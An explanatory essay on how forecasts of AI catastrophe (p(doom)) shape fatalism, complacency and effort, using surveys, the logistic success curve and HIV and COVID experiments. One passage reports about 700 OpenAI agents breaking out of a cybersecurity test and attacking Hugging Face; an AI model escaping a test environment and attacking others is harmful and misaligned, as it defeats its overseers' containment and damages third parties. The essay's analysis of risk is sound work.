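# How forecasts of AI catastrophe change behaviour: fatalism, complacency, desperation and motivation

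## Published probabilities of AI catastrophe and the responses to them

A p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers, company executives and professional forecasters have published such figures for years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures ranging from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher).

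People who hear a high probability of AI catastrophe may decide that nothing is worth trying, or they may change careers in response. A low probability can make precautions look like a waste of money. Because the danger depends partly on what people do about it, a forecast that changes their behaviour can also change the probability of catastrophe.

Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned and accused both of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend), publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's post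 had over 110 million views. It noted that people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, whereas almost nobody outside would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

### What a figure states

To understand someone's 10% estimate of AI catastrophe, readers need to know which outcome it covers, by when, and on what assumptions. People who quote the estimate leave out most of this.

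Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. One person can also give these outcomes very different probabilities. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from AI safety and neighbouring fields gave their probabilities of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. The median included answers from two respondents who viewed disempowerment differently. One put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought need not make the future bad. The other refused to count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it.

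The deadline is also easy to misreport. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which in September 2026 means by about September 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but then restated the claim as a greater than 10% chance by 2030. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed it to "this decade". If the yearly risk were constant, moving the deadline to the end of 2030 would roughly double the claim, because a 10% risk over ten years comes to only about 4.4% by then, and a 10% risk by then comes to about 22% over ten years.

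Some forecasts are conditional. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit known for its very high estimates of AI risk, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* describes the condition as companies building superhuman AI with present methods. Soares's unconditional forecast is lower. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* reports that he puts the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 50%. The two claims are consistent, since a person who is 95% sure that such a system would kill everyone, and who sees a 60% chance that somebody will build one in time for it to do so within ten years, would put the chance of extinction in that period at 57%.

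Forecasts also depend on assumptions about policy, which forecasters often leave unstated. A reader commenting on Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that some optimistic forecasts must already assume that governments will ban or curb the technology. If so, experts' lack of worry doesn't show that regulation is unnecessary, since they may be unworried because they expect regulation. There is some evidence of this in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which presents the answers of a standing panel of AI experts, together with superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. Some of those forecasters expected early disasters to trigger protective rules before a catastrophe could happen.

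Three published estimates of 10% differ in the outcome, deadline and assumptions behind them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. The median AI researcher in the latest survey by AI Impacts, a research project that has polled the field since 2016, also gave 10%, but for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 10% chance that, before 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030. On the same assumption, the panel's median was 1% for 2030 and 5% for 2050, so these experts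 are much less alarmed than Hinton.

### The current range

The table gives the main figures and their definitions. The details of the AI Impacts survey come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, and those for the forecasting site Metaculus come from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The superforecasters' figure is older and comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median AI expert in that tournament gave 3%.

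| Who | Outcome | By when, and on what condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares, in IBTimes UK | Extinction | Within the next decade | Over 50% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, in IBTimes UK | Extinction | Over a few decades | 10–20% |
| AI researchers, December 2024, in Portfolio | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
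| AI experts, May–June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute | Death of over 10% of people | By 2100, if progress is rapid | Median 10% |
| The same experts | The same | By 2100, if progress is slow | Median 2% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026, in *The Economics of p(doom)* | Extinction or near-extinction | By 2100, AI's share of the total | About 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |

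This spread comes partly from differing definitions, but much more from who answered. People who think AI catastrophe unlikely seldom become leaders in AI safety, so the 25% median describes people who joined the field because they were worried. Even among them, the middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%.

The AI Impacts sample is broader, but only about 10% of the researchers invited replied. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it drew names from. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the 2023 round. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine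 able to outdo people at every task. AI Impacts points out in its *FAQ* that 95% of those who started the 2023 questionnaire finished it. Few sceptics can therefore have dropped out partway, but the figure doesn't account for any who never started.

Survey results also suggest that many respondents hold no precise probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that different researchers in the 2023 round received different versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for the general version and 10% for a version confined to one cause, the inability of humans to control advanced AI. One route to an outcome cannot be more probable than the outcome by any route, so either the wording or chance differences between the groups must have produced the gap.

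Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such probabilities is making a wild guess: "They're just giving you their gut feeling." *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague punditry, which was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. This method can't identify who is good at forecasting human extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecasts.

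Forecasts of smaller disasters can be scored, and they show a different pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. So a forecaster can think extinction very unlikely and still expect serious trouble, which someone who hears only the extinction figure would miss.

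### From a number to an action

Before a published probability can affect what people do, they have to believe it, or at least move their own estimate towards it. They then have to judge efficacy, meaning whether an action would work and whether they are able to take it.

Axios found that many readers of Hubinger's post treated it as a communications blunder, or as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, rather than as a forecast. How people react to a forecast they do accept depends on how likely they already thought catastrophe was. An estimate of 10% will alarm someone who has never thought about the matter, but may relieve someone who has just read Soares.

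Believing that AI could cause a catastrophe does not by itself determine how people respond. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Fearing extinction while using a chatbot need not be hypocritical, because one person who stops does not change the risk, and a user may continue for that reason. Experts are similarly divided. In the AI Impacts survey, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparable, yet when asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

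Interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2026 show that how AI researchers respond to the danger depends on whether they think they can reduce it. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more but stays because he believes his work there lowers it, and says he would leave if he stopped believing that. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he had concluded that AI development needs real government oversight. Both men take the danger seriously but disagree about where a person can do something about it.

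Four responses to a forecast matter most here. The first is giving up, which stems from fatalism, the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever one does. Fatalism does not require a p(doom) near 100%, since a person can put the risk at 20% and still think that nobody can change it. Soares puts the risk at more than 50%, but he insists that catastrophe is avoidable and campaigns for governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI systems.

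The opposite response is to work harder. The listener takes a high probability as a reason to give more time, money or political effort to prevention, which requires some confidence that the effort will make a difference.

Complacency means taking less precaution than the risk warrants because one has been reassured. The related idea of risk compensation means taking more risk in response to a real or perceived gain in safety, as when a driver with better brakes goes faster. People usually relax after good news, which can be good only by comparison. If the estimated probability of catastrophe drops from 50% to 20%, people may feel relieved, although 20% would still be an appalling risk.

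Someone who thinks the ordinary course will probably fail may respond by gambling on a high-variance strategy, a plan with a wide range of possible results, including some much worse than those of the alternative. This can feel to them like working harder, but the plan may also increase the danger.

The same high probability can lead to three of these responses, so the probability alone does not predict how people will react.

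### Why cause is hard to show

It is hard to learn how p(doom) figures affect behaviour by comparing people with high and low figures, because worried people choose their surroundings. In a survey taken before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment in the 40–60% band, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection, along with differences in wording and date. Every comparison between AI safety staff and everyone else has the same problem. The staff may have entered the field because they were worried, or years among worried colleagues may have raised their figures, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects. Individual cases are also hard to interpret. Soares stopped paying into his pension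 after he had switched to full-time alignment research, so his belief, job and savings all changed at around the same time.

The effects of forecasts are also hard to separate from those of events happening around the same time. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September Coxon resigned, Hubinger gave a probability of 10%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development. In the same weeks Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was convening his colleagues for a briefing on AI's dangers. If demands for regulation rose that month, it would be difficult to tell how much the probabilities contributed and how much the attack did.

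The evidence is often a reported opinion or intention, because a questionnaire can collect those in minutes, while behaviour takes months to observe. People's explanations of their past behaviour are not much more reliable. Nanda may be right about why he stays at Google DeepMind, but his explanation also lets a worried person keep a good job. His colleague Mary Phuong invited viewers of the same series to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented among them.

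Experiments can remove part of this uncertainty. If researchers randomly assign people to read a high or a low probability of catastrophe, neither self-selection nor the week's news can explain a difference between the groups. But researchers still have to follow participants after the questionnaire to learn whether they act differently.

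## How much effort is worth at different probabilities of survival

Experiments could show whether people work less after hearing a high probability of catastrophe, but not whether they would be right to. Cicero's *De fato* ("On Fate", 44 BC) describes an argument for doing nothing, which runs roughly as follows for a patient deciding whether to call a doctor. You are fated either to recover or not to recover, and whichever it is will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Philosophers named this the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

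The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but still thought the argument failed. He said that some events will happen whatever anyone does, such as Socrates's death on a day fixed by fate. But fate can't have decided that Laius will father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman, and Milo can't wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. Recovery may depend on the doctor in the same way, so that fate includes both the doctor's visit and the cure. The translation at the Logic Museum uses the word "condestinate" for such linked events.

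Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, objected that if earlier causes settle everything, including whether the patient calls the doctor, then nothing is in the patient's power, and he thought it plain that some things are. The dispute continues. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one later version of the idle argument as a successful attack on the Stoics. But Carneades's objection is about freedom, and Chrysippus's practical point doesn't depend on whether it succeeds. A patient who skips the doctor because the outcome is already settled may be giving up what would have led to recovery.

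The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* (2002) defines fatalism strictly, as the view that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do. A high probability of disaster doesn't imply this, or the looser belief that the outcome will be the same whatever people do. Suppose that 10% of the people who catch a disease survive it. The rate could be 10% because half of them get a treatment that triples their chance of survival, from 5% to 15%, but it could also be 10% if treatment did nothing. To justify refusing treatment, a patient needs to know how much it helps, which can't be worked out from the overall survival rate.

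A forecast of AI catastrophe doesn't show how much efforts to prevent it would help. A more modest argument for giving up is that effort would help, but too little to be worth the trouble. Assessing that argument requires some idea of how much a given amount of work changes the chance of survival.

### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI think about this with the logistic curve, which is common in statistics. Let p be the probability of survival, meaning here that AI causes neither extinction nor a permanent loss of human control. The odds of survival are p/(1 − p), so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 90% chance means odds of 9. Let x be the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. Then e^x = p/(1 − p), and solving for p gives

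p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

On a graph this is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Its slope is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%.

The main assumption is that a given amount of effort adds the same amount to x wherever x starts, and so multiplies the odds of survival by a fixed factor. The table shows the effect of work that doubles those odds, which adds about 0.69 to x.

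| Survival before | Odds before | Survival after the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 18% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 67% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 95% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Effort can therefore look pointless to people who are nearly sure of either catastrophe or safety. Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.9%, which leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and work that doubled the odds of survival would add about a tenth of a percentage point. If LeCun is right that the danger is below 0.01%, the same work would add less than 0.005 points. The median estimate among the AI safety leaders was 25%, which implies a 75% chance of survival, and the same work would raise that to about 86%. The comparison is rough because these estimates don't share a definition or a deadline.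 Even so, on this curve, someone who agrees with the leaders should expect the same work to achieve about a hundred times as much as someone who agrees with Yampolskiy should.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue, uses the example of a badly run company that makes trading drones. An investor begs a security expert called Coral to help, arguing that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral answers that hard work doesn't add ten percentage points to the chances of a project like this. If the odds start at 1,000,000 to 1 against, good advice might improve them fivefold to 200,000 to 1 against, and the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. Coral advises giving up on projects that nobody can save, but would make the effort for one with a 15% chance, which the same fivefold improvement in the odds would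 raise to 47%.

That is sensible for an investor, who can put the money into another company. Someone who gives up on human survival can only move to a different cause, and so many lives are at stake that even a tiny increase in the probability of survival may be worth a lot. Suppose that 10,000 people working together could double the odds of survival, and that eight billion lives depend on it. Each person's average share of the gain would be about 130,000 expected lives if the probability of survival started at 50%, and about 800 if it started at 0.1%. An extreme pessimist could reasonably leave for a cause in which one person can save more than 800 lives, but would be wrong to call the work pointless.

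### Log-odds as a measure of progress

In a 2022 essay offering mainly advice on morale, Yudkowsky proposed judging projects by how much they add to humanity's log-odds of survival, measured in bits. A project that doubles the odds counts for one bit whether the probability of survival starts at 0.1% or 50%, although the probability rises over 150 times as much from 50%.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's factual claims but liked measuring progress in log-odds of survival, because it helps pessimists and optimists agree about how useful a piece of work is. He imagined research that cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Christiano would say that the work had halved the risk, while Yudkowsky would say that it had barely reduced it. In log-odds they nearly agree, since the odds of survival slightly more than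 double for both of them. Another participant in the discussion compared this to picking a combination lock without knowing how many dials it has. Finding one digit makes a random guess at the combination ten times as likely to succeed, however many dials there are.

But why would research add a constant amount to the log-odds? One commenter offered a simple model. Suppose that humanity survives only if the quality of alignment research exceeds some threshold T. The quality actually achieved is an average level m, which more work raises, plus luck. If luck follows a logistic distribution with spread s, the chance of clearing the threshold is

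p = 1/(1 + e^(−(m − T)/s)).

The log-odds are then (m − T)/s, so each unit of research adds 1/s to them, whatever the threshold T is. A pessimist and an optimist can therefore disagree about how far away T is and still agree on how much progress a project has made.

The main objection to log-odds as a goal is that people's survival depends on the absolute probability. The two measures rank projects the same way when the projects' effects are certain, because log-odds rise whenever the probability does, but they can rank gambles differently. Another commenter compared a plan that gives a 0.5% chance of survival with one that is equally likely to give a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The gamble is better, since its overall chance of survival is 0.55%. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only 0.32%, so a person who maximised average log-odds would choose the worse plan. Below 50%, such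 a person would even have a reason to avoid learning how bad things are, because spreading out their possible estimates lowers the average log-odds.

Defenders of log-odds treat them as a short-term guide and compare the problem to betting. A gambler who expects many more bets should refuse one with a 51% chance of doubling their money and a 49% chance of bankruptcy. Similarly, someone who starts with very poor odds of survival and expects more chances to improve them may do better to collect modest improvements than to stake everything on one plan. However, anyone who confidently expects to double the odds ten times should already put survival at about 50%, because ten doublings would raise it from 0.1% to just over 50%.

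Log-odds are useful for comparing contributions to the same problem, especially when people disagree about how hard it is. They are a poor guide to how much money or time the problem deserves, because that depends on how many percentage points the work would add to the chance of survival and on what those resources could do elsewhere.

### Uncertainty about the starting point

The table treats each starting probability as known, but hardly anyone can claim to know theirs. *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the future of advanced AI, explains why this matters with the example of a campaign for a city council bill. The campaigner might give the bill a 50% chance because the council members are undecided, or because the mayor has already decided and most members will follow, but the campaigner doesn't know which way. Lobbying is likely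 to do more good in the first case.

To see how much this matters, let m now stand for a person's average estimate of p. The average slope of the curve is the average of p − p². Since the average of p² equals m² plus the variance of the estimates, the expected benefit of a small effort is proportional to

m(1 − m) − variance.

For a given average, more uncertainty about p always lowers the expected benefit of doubling the odds of survival. Suppose someone thinks the true chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%, for an average of about 25%. Doubling the odds would add 0.1 points if 0.1% is correct and 16.7 points if 50% is correct, so they should expect a gain of about 8 points. Someone who is sure of 25% should expect a gain of 15 points, to 40%. Two people who state the same p(doom) can therefore reasonably differ by almost a factor of two in how much they expect work on the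 problem to achieve.

The reduction is seldom much larger than that. Someone who considers every probability from 0% to 100% equally likely still expects a small effort to achieve two-thirds as much as someone certain of 50% would expect. Forethought estimated a reduction of about 60% for the chance that humanity, if it survives, goes on to a mostly great future. It guessed that the reduction for survival is smaller because there is more evidence about survival. Nuclear near misses, for instance, are evidence that survival was not guaranteed. These estimates depend on one writer's judgement about which probabilities are plausible, so they are better read as a worked example than as a measurement.

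Doubt has the opposite effect on people with extreme estimates, because it also moves their average towards the middle. Someone certain that the chance of survival is 0.1% expects doubling the odds to add 0.1 percentage points. If they admit a 10% chance that the true figure is 50%, they should expect about 1.8 points, nearly all of it from the possibility that they were too pessimistic. For an optimist certain of 99.9%, the same doubt raises the expected gain from 0.05 points to about 1.7. Researchers' survey answers seem to shift with the wording of the question, so it would be strange if many of them were certain enough of 0.1% or 99.9% to dismiss the work altogether.

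### Where the curve may be wrong

All of these figures depend on a unit of effort moving the log-odds by the same amount everywhere. Forethought cautions that the amount can vary enormously between problems, and between successive units of effort on the same problem. The variance formula no longer holds if work accomplishes more in worlds where the problem is easy than in worlds where it is hard, or the reverse.

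The shape of the curve also matters at the extremes. The threshold model gives a logistic curve only because it assumes that luck follows a logistic distribution. If luck instead follows a bell curve, on which extreme results are rarer, research that raises survival from 50% to 84% would raise it from 0.13% to 2.3%, whereas the logistic curve predicts a rise to only 0.7%. The pessimist still gains far fewer percentage points than the person who started at 50%, but nearly four times as many as the logistic curve implies. Nobody has data that could show which distribution is right for AI.

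Effort may also achieve almost nothing until the work is nearly complete. Yudkowsky argued in his 2022 essay that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. If so, persuading two companies delays the catastrophe by about a year, while persuading every company that could build a system that dangerous might prevent it. Someone who judged the campaign by its early results would badly underrate what finishing it could do, but they might also spend years on it without ever persuading enough companies to make a difference.

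A single curve fits poorly when humanity has to survive several independent dangers. If there are two, and humanity has a 50% chance of surviving each, its overall chance is 25%. Doubling the odds of surviving one of them raises the overall chance to 33%, whereas doubling the overall odds would raise it to 40%. If the other danger left only a 10% chance of survival, doubling the odds on the first would add less than 2 points. Forethought draws a practical rule from this kind of multiplication, which is that when several things must all go right, people working on one should act as if they were optimistic about the others, because their success matters most if the others do go right.

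Finally, some effort makes things worse. Research that makes AI systems easier to control also makes them easier to sell, and the profits can pay for more powerful systems that nobody knows how to control. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of doubling the odds of survival and a 40% chance of halving them. For someone who puts the probability of survival at 50%, the expected gain is about 3 percentage points, compared with almost 17 if the project were certain to double the odds. If the project were more likely to halve the odds than to double them, that person would do better not to work on it.

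## How high stated risk can lower effort

On the logistic curve, someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe gains little from extra work. Kremer (1996) made a similar argument about AIDS in *Integrating Behavioral Choice into Epidemiological Models of AIDS*. He argued that a higher risk of HIV gives people with little sexual activity a reason to cut back, but may make the most active people fatalistic, so that they cut back only slightly or even take more risks. When the less active people cut back, they make up a smaller share of the available partners, which makes sex more dangerous for everyone else.

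This is rational fatalism, because it comes from weighing costs against benefits and does not require despair.

### How the calculation works

Suppose that a person faces n exposures to a disease, each with the same independent risk r of infection, and that being infected twice is no worse than being infected once. The chance of escaping every time is (1 − r)^n, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − r)^n. Skipping one exposure lowers the total risk by

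(1 − r)^(n−1) − (1 − r)^n = r(1 − r)^(n−1).

Here r is the chance that the skipped exposure would have infected the person, and (1 − r)^(n−1) is the chance that none of the others does. Skipping one exposure prevents infection only if both conditions hold. As r rises, the first factor grows and the second shrinks. Their product rises until r = 1/n and then falls. The table shows the result for ten exposures.

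| Risk per exposure | Total risk from ten exposures | Reduction from skipping one, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.9 |
| 3% | 26.3% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 65.1% | 3.9 |
| 20% | 89.3% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

Someone who faces many exposures and learns that the risk from each is 50% rather than 10% has more to fear but much less reason to skip one. A health campaign that exaggerates a risk to encourage caution could therefore lead some people to take fewer precautions.

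This assumes that the other nine exposures happen. A person who can avoid all ten can eliminate the risk, and has more reason to do so when the risk is higher. Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, gives two reasons why exposures may be beyond a person's control. Some have already happened, so the person may already be infected. Future exposures can be hard to prevent, because condoms break and some people cannot refuse sex.

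A rough equivalent for AI would be ten companies, each building a system with an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Persuading one of them to stop would lower the total risk by only 0.1 percentage points. Persuading nine would lower it from 99.9% to 50%, and persuading the tenth would remove the rest. This gives campaigners a reason to give up if they can only ever reach one company, but not if they are working towards a treaty that binds all ten. If the risks were not independent, and all ten systems would turn out safe or dangerous together because the companies use the same methods, stopping fewer than ten would achieve nothing, however high or low the risk.

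Few people who publish a p(doom) give one high enough for this calculation to favour giving up. In the table, skipping one exposure is worth slightly more when the total risk is 89% than when it is 26%. If AI risk worked like this, someone whose estimate rose from the AI safety leaders' median of 25% to almost 90% would have a little more reason to work on the problem. A small contribution would become nearly worthless only at estimates well above 90%.

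### Experiments on infectious disease

Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Fatalism, beliefs, and behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, tested whether people respond this way in an online experiment with 3,610 residents of the United States and Britain. They showed one group the top of the range of expert estimates of how infectious the virus was and a second group the bottom, and they also had a control group. The fieldwork ran from 26 to 29 March 2020, according to Akesson's registry entry, *Beliefs and behaviors about COVID-19* (2020).

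People who came to believe that the virus was more infectious became less willing to keep their distance from others. This was an average effect, so it doesn't show how many participants were fatalistic. Kerwin points out that the experiment also didn't find the pattern that rational fatalism predicts, in which raising people's estimates makes those with low initial estimates more careful and those with high ones less careful. Participants may have been reasoning about exposures they couldn't avoid, or may have found the news disheartening. They reported only what they were willing to do, and some may have behaved differently.

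In 2012, Kerwin randomly assigned 70 villages in Malawi's southern district of Zomba to a treatment or a control group. His interviewers asked 1,503 sexually active adults aged 18 to 49 about their actual sexual behaviour, and reached 1,292 of them again one to four months later. In the treatment villages, they also explained that a person who regularly has unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10% chance of catching HIV in a year, which is roughly 1 in 1,000 for each act.

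The median participant had overstated the risk per act by a factor of nearly a thousand and thought infection was almost certain. A Malawian school textbook may have encouraged this belief, since its only reference to the transmission rate is a story about a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex. In the control group, the average estimate for one act with an infected partner was 74%. The information lowered estimates by almost 40 percentage points.

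The treatment increased sexual activity by 11% on average, which is the risk compensation that economists would expect. But among the 112 participants with the highest initial estimates, about 9% of the sample, sexual activity fell by 49%, or about 0.8 acts a week. The treatment also raised the share of this fatalistic group who reported taking an HIV test after the first interview by about 25 percentage points. Learning that infection was avoidable made people who had thought it almost unavoidable more careful and more interested in finding out whether they were infected.

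It is less clear whether they made anything like the calculation above. Within the fatalistic group, people who had been more sexually active before the study cut back by 64%, nearly three times as much as the others. That fits the theory, since more exposures lower the level of risk at which giving up makes sense. But in Kerwin's version of the model, that level is 22% per act for someone with four unavoidable exposures, whereas participants' behaviour changed abruptly at beliefs above 80%. He suggests they may have used a cruder rule, in which a little exposure is safe and anything beyond some cutoff makes infection certain. If people think about AI in the same way, an estimated 60% chance of catastrophe may discourage hardly anyone, while a claim that catastrophe is certain may discourage many.

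The evidence on whether past or future exposures drive fatalism is also weak. Kerwin's 2018 draft of *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?* reported stronger fatalism among people who thought they might already have HIV. In the 2022 version, that difference is not statistically significant, and he concludes that people were mainly reacting to future exposures they felt unable to avoid. Only 43 of the 112 people thought they might be infected, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. For AI, the closest equivalent to feeling unable to avoid future exposure is believing that if one company holds back, another will build the dangerous system anyway.

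The study has other weaknesses:

- Chance decided who received the information, but not who held extreme beliefs to begin with. The fatalistic group was older than the rest and had been sexually active for longer, though the result survived when Kerwin adjusted for such differences.
- The result depends on how he measured beliefs. He multiplied each person's estimate of the risk per act by their estimate of how many attractive local people had HIV, and when he separated the two, only the second produced the pattern. He explains that nearly half the sample put the first at 100%, so it could hardly tell them apart.
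- Kerwin (2020) registered the trial eight years after the fieldwork. He had, however, already used the same measures in a paper he wrote before the experiment, which makes it less likely that he picked them to get this result.

The most important limitation in applying this experiment to AI is that its information lowered people's estimates. In theory, raising estimates should have an equally strong opposite effect, but the experiment shows only that good news can reduce fatalism, not that a frightening figure would create it in someone who wasn't already fatalistic.

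Another experiment in Malawi had a similar result, perhaps for a different reason. In *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors*, Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues (2020) gave people aged 45 and over information about mortality risks, because people in poor countries are often too pessimistic about their own survival. A year later, the participants were less likely to have risky sex and had invested more in farming. They may have become more hopeful about their own future, but Ciancio and colleagues point out that participants also expected people with HIV to live longer, which makes a new partner more likely to be infected. Some may therefore have become careful because sex seemed more dangerous.

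These findings only partly apply to AI. A villager who avoids infection gets most of the benefit personally, while someone who works on AI safety makes a tiny difference to a benefit that everybody shares. People could use that as an excuse for doing nothing at any p(doom), including 5%. But worried people are the ones who join the field. If fatalism is concentrated among people with the most extreme beliefs, it could be much more common among the few thousand people who do the work than among villagers, 9% of whom showed it.

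### Despair when effort still pays

People can also stop working because they are depressed, exhausted or too frightened to concentrate, which may have nothing to do with their estimate of the odds. Someone who puts humanity's chance of survival at 50% has good reason to work on the problem but may still be unable to. Someone who decides the work is hopeless and moves to another cause may be cheerful. News of a workable treaty could bring that person back, but might not help someone who is unable to work and may need rest or treatment.

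The main figures on despair come from a survey of 80 people that Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website Clearer Thinking, described on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The median respondent reported six psychological problems. The most common was difficulty switching off from work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome, the fear of being exposed as a fraud (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Hopelessness or depression was much less common, at 29%, and 22% reported a fear of death. Few respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder. Most were still functioning but found it hard to rest and stay motivated.

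About half (52%) thought that these problems had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. It is hard to tell how much of this strain comes from believing that AI may kill everyone. The sample included people who work on animal welfare and other causes, and people with problems may have been more willing to answer. The reported figures also don't separate respondents with a high p(doom) from those with a low one. The most common complaints are familiar from many demanding jobs, while hopelessness, which we would expect a fatalist to feel, was well down the list.

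One reader of the results used a chatbot to find comparable figures for young academics, and they were not very different. In a *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. A meta-analysis of 15,626 doctoral students found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24%. Frequent impostor feelings were less common than in the AI safety results, at 42% in a study of 302 Australian doctoral students. The questions differed too much for close comparison, but the reader suspected that long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers explain much of the distress in AI safety, and that people in the field find it more flattering to blame their worry about the world.

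Another reader objected that academia is known for poor pay and insecure jobs, while AI safety is well funded. If people in a richer field are just as unhappy, the subject itself may be the cause. But many jobs in AI safety are insecure too. A 2025 estimate put the number of jobs at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety at the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time positions, probably an undercount. People who run training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. So the comparison can't show how much of the distress comes from thinking about extinction.

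Distress also doesn't necessarily reduce how much people work. A third reader pointed out that believing the stakes are enormous makes people anxious but also leads them to change careers and work long hours. A researcher who can't switch off at night may be doing more than they would if they were less worried, at least until they burn out. The survey question covered whether psychological problems reduced people's effectiveness, but not how much the same worry had added to it.

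### Accusations against pessimists

Some people blame particular pessimists for the loss of motivation. Yudkowsky conceded in his 2022 essay that it may be hard to keep fighting when doubling the chance of survival only takes it "from 0% to 0%". In response, Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) called Yudkowsky's message demotivating and depressing. In a comment below the post, Ladish wrote that he had spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation "had taken a hit" from Yudkowsky's constant talk of how every plan would fail. Ladish was fairly sure the effect was real but didn't know how large.

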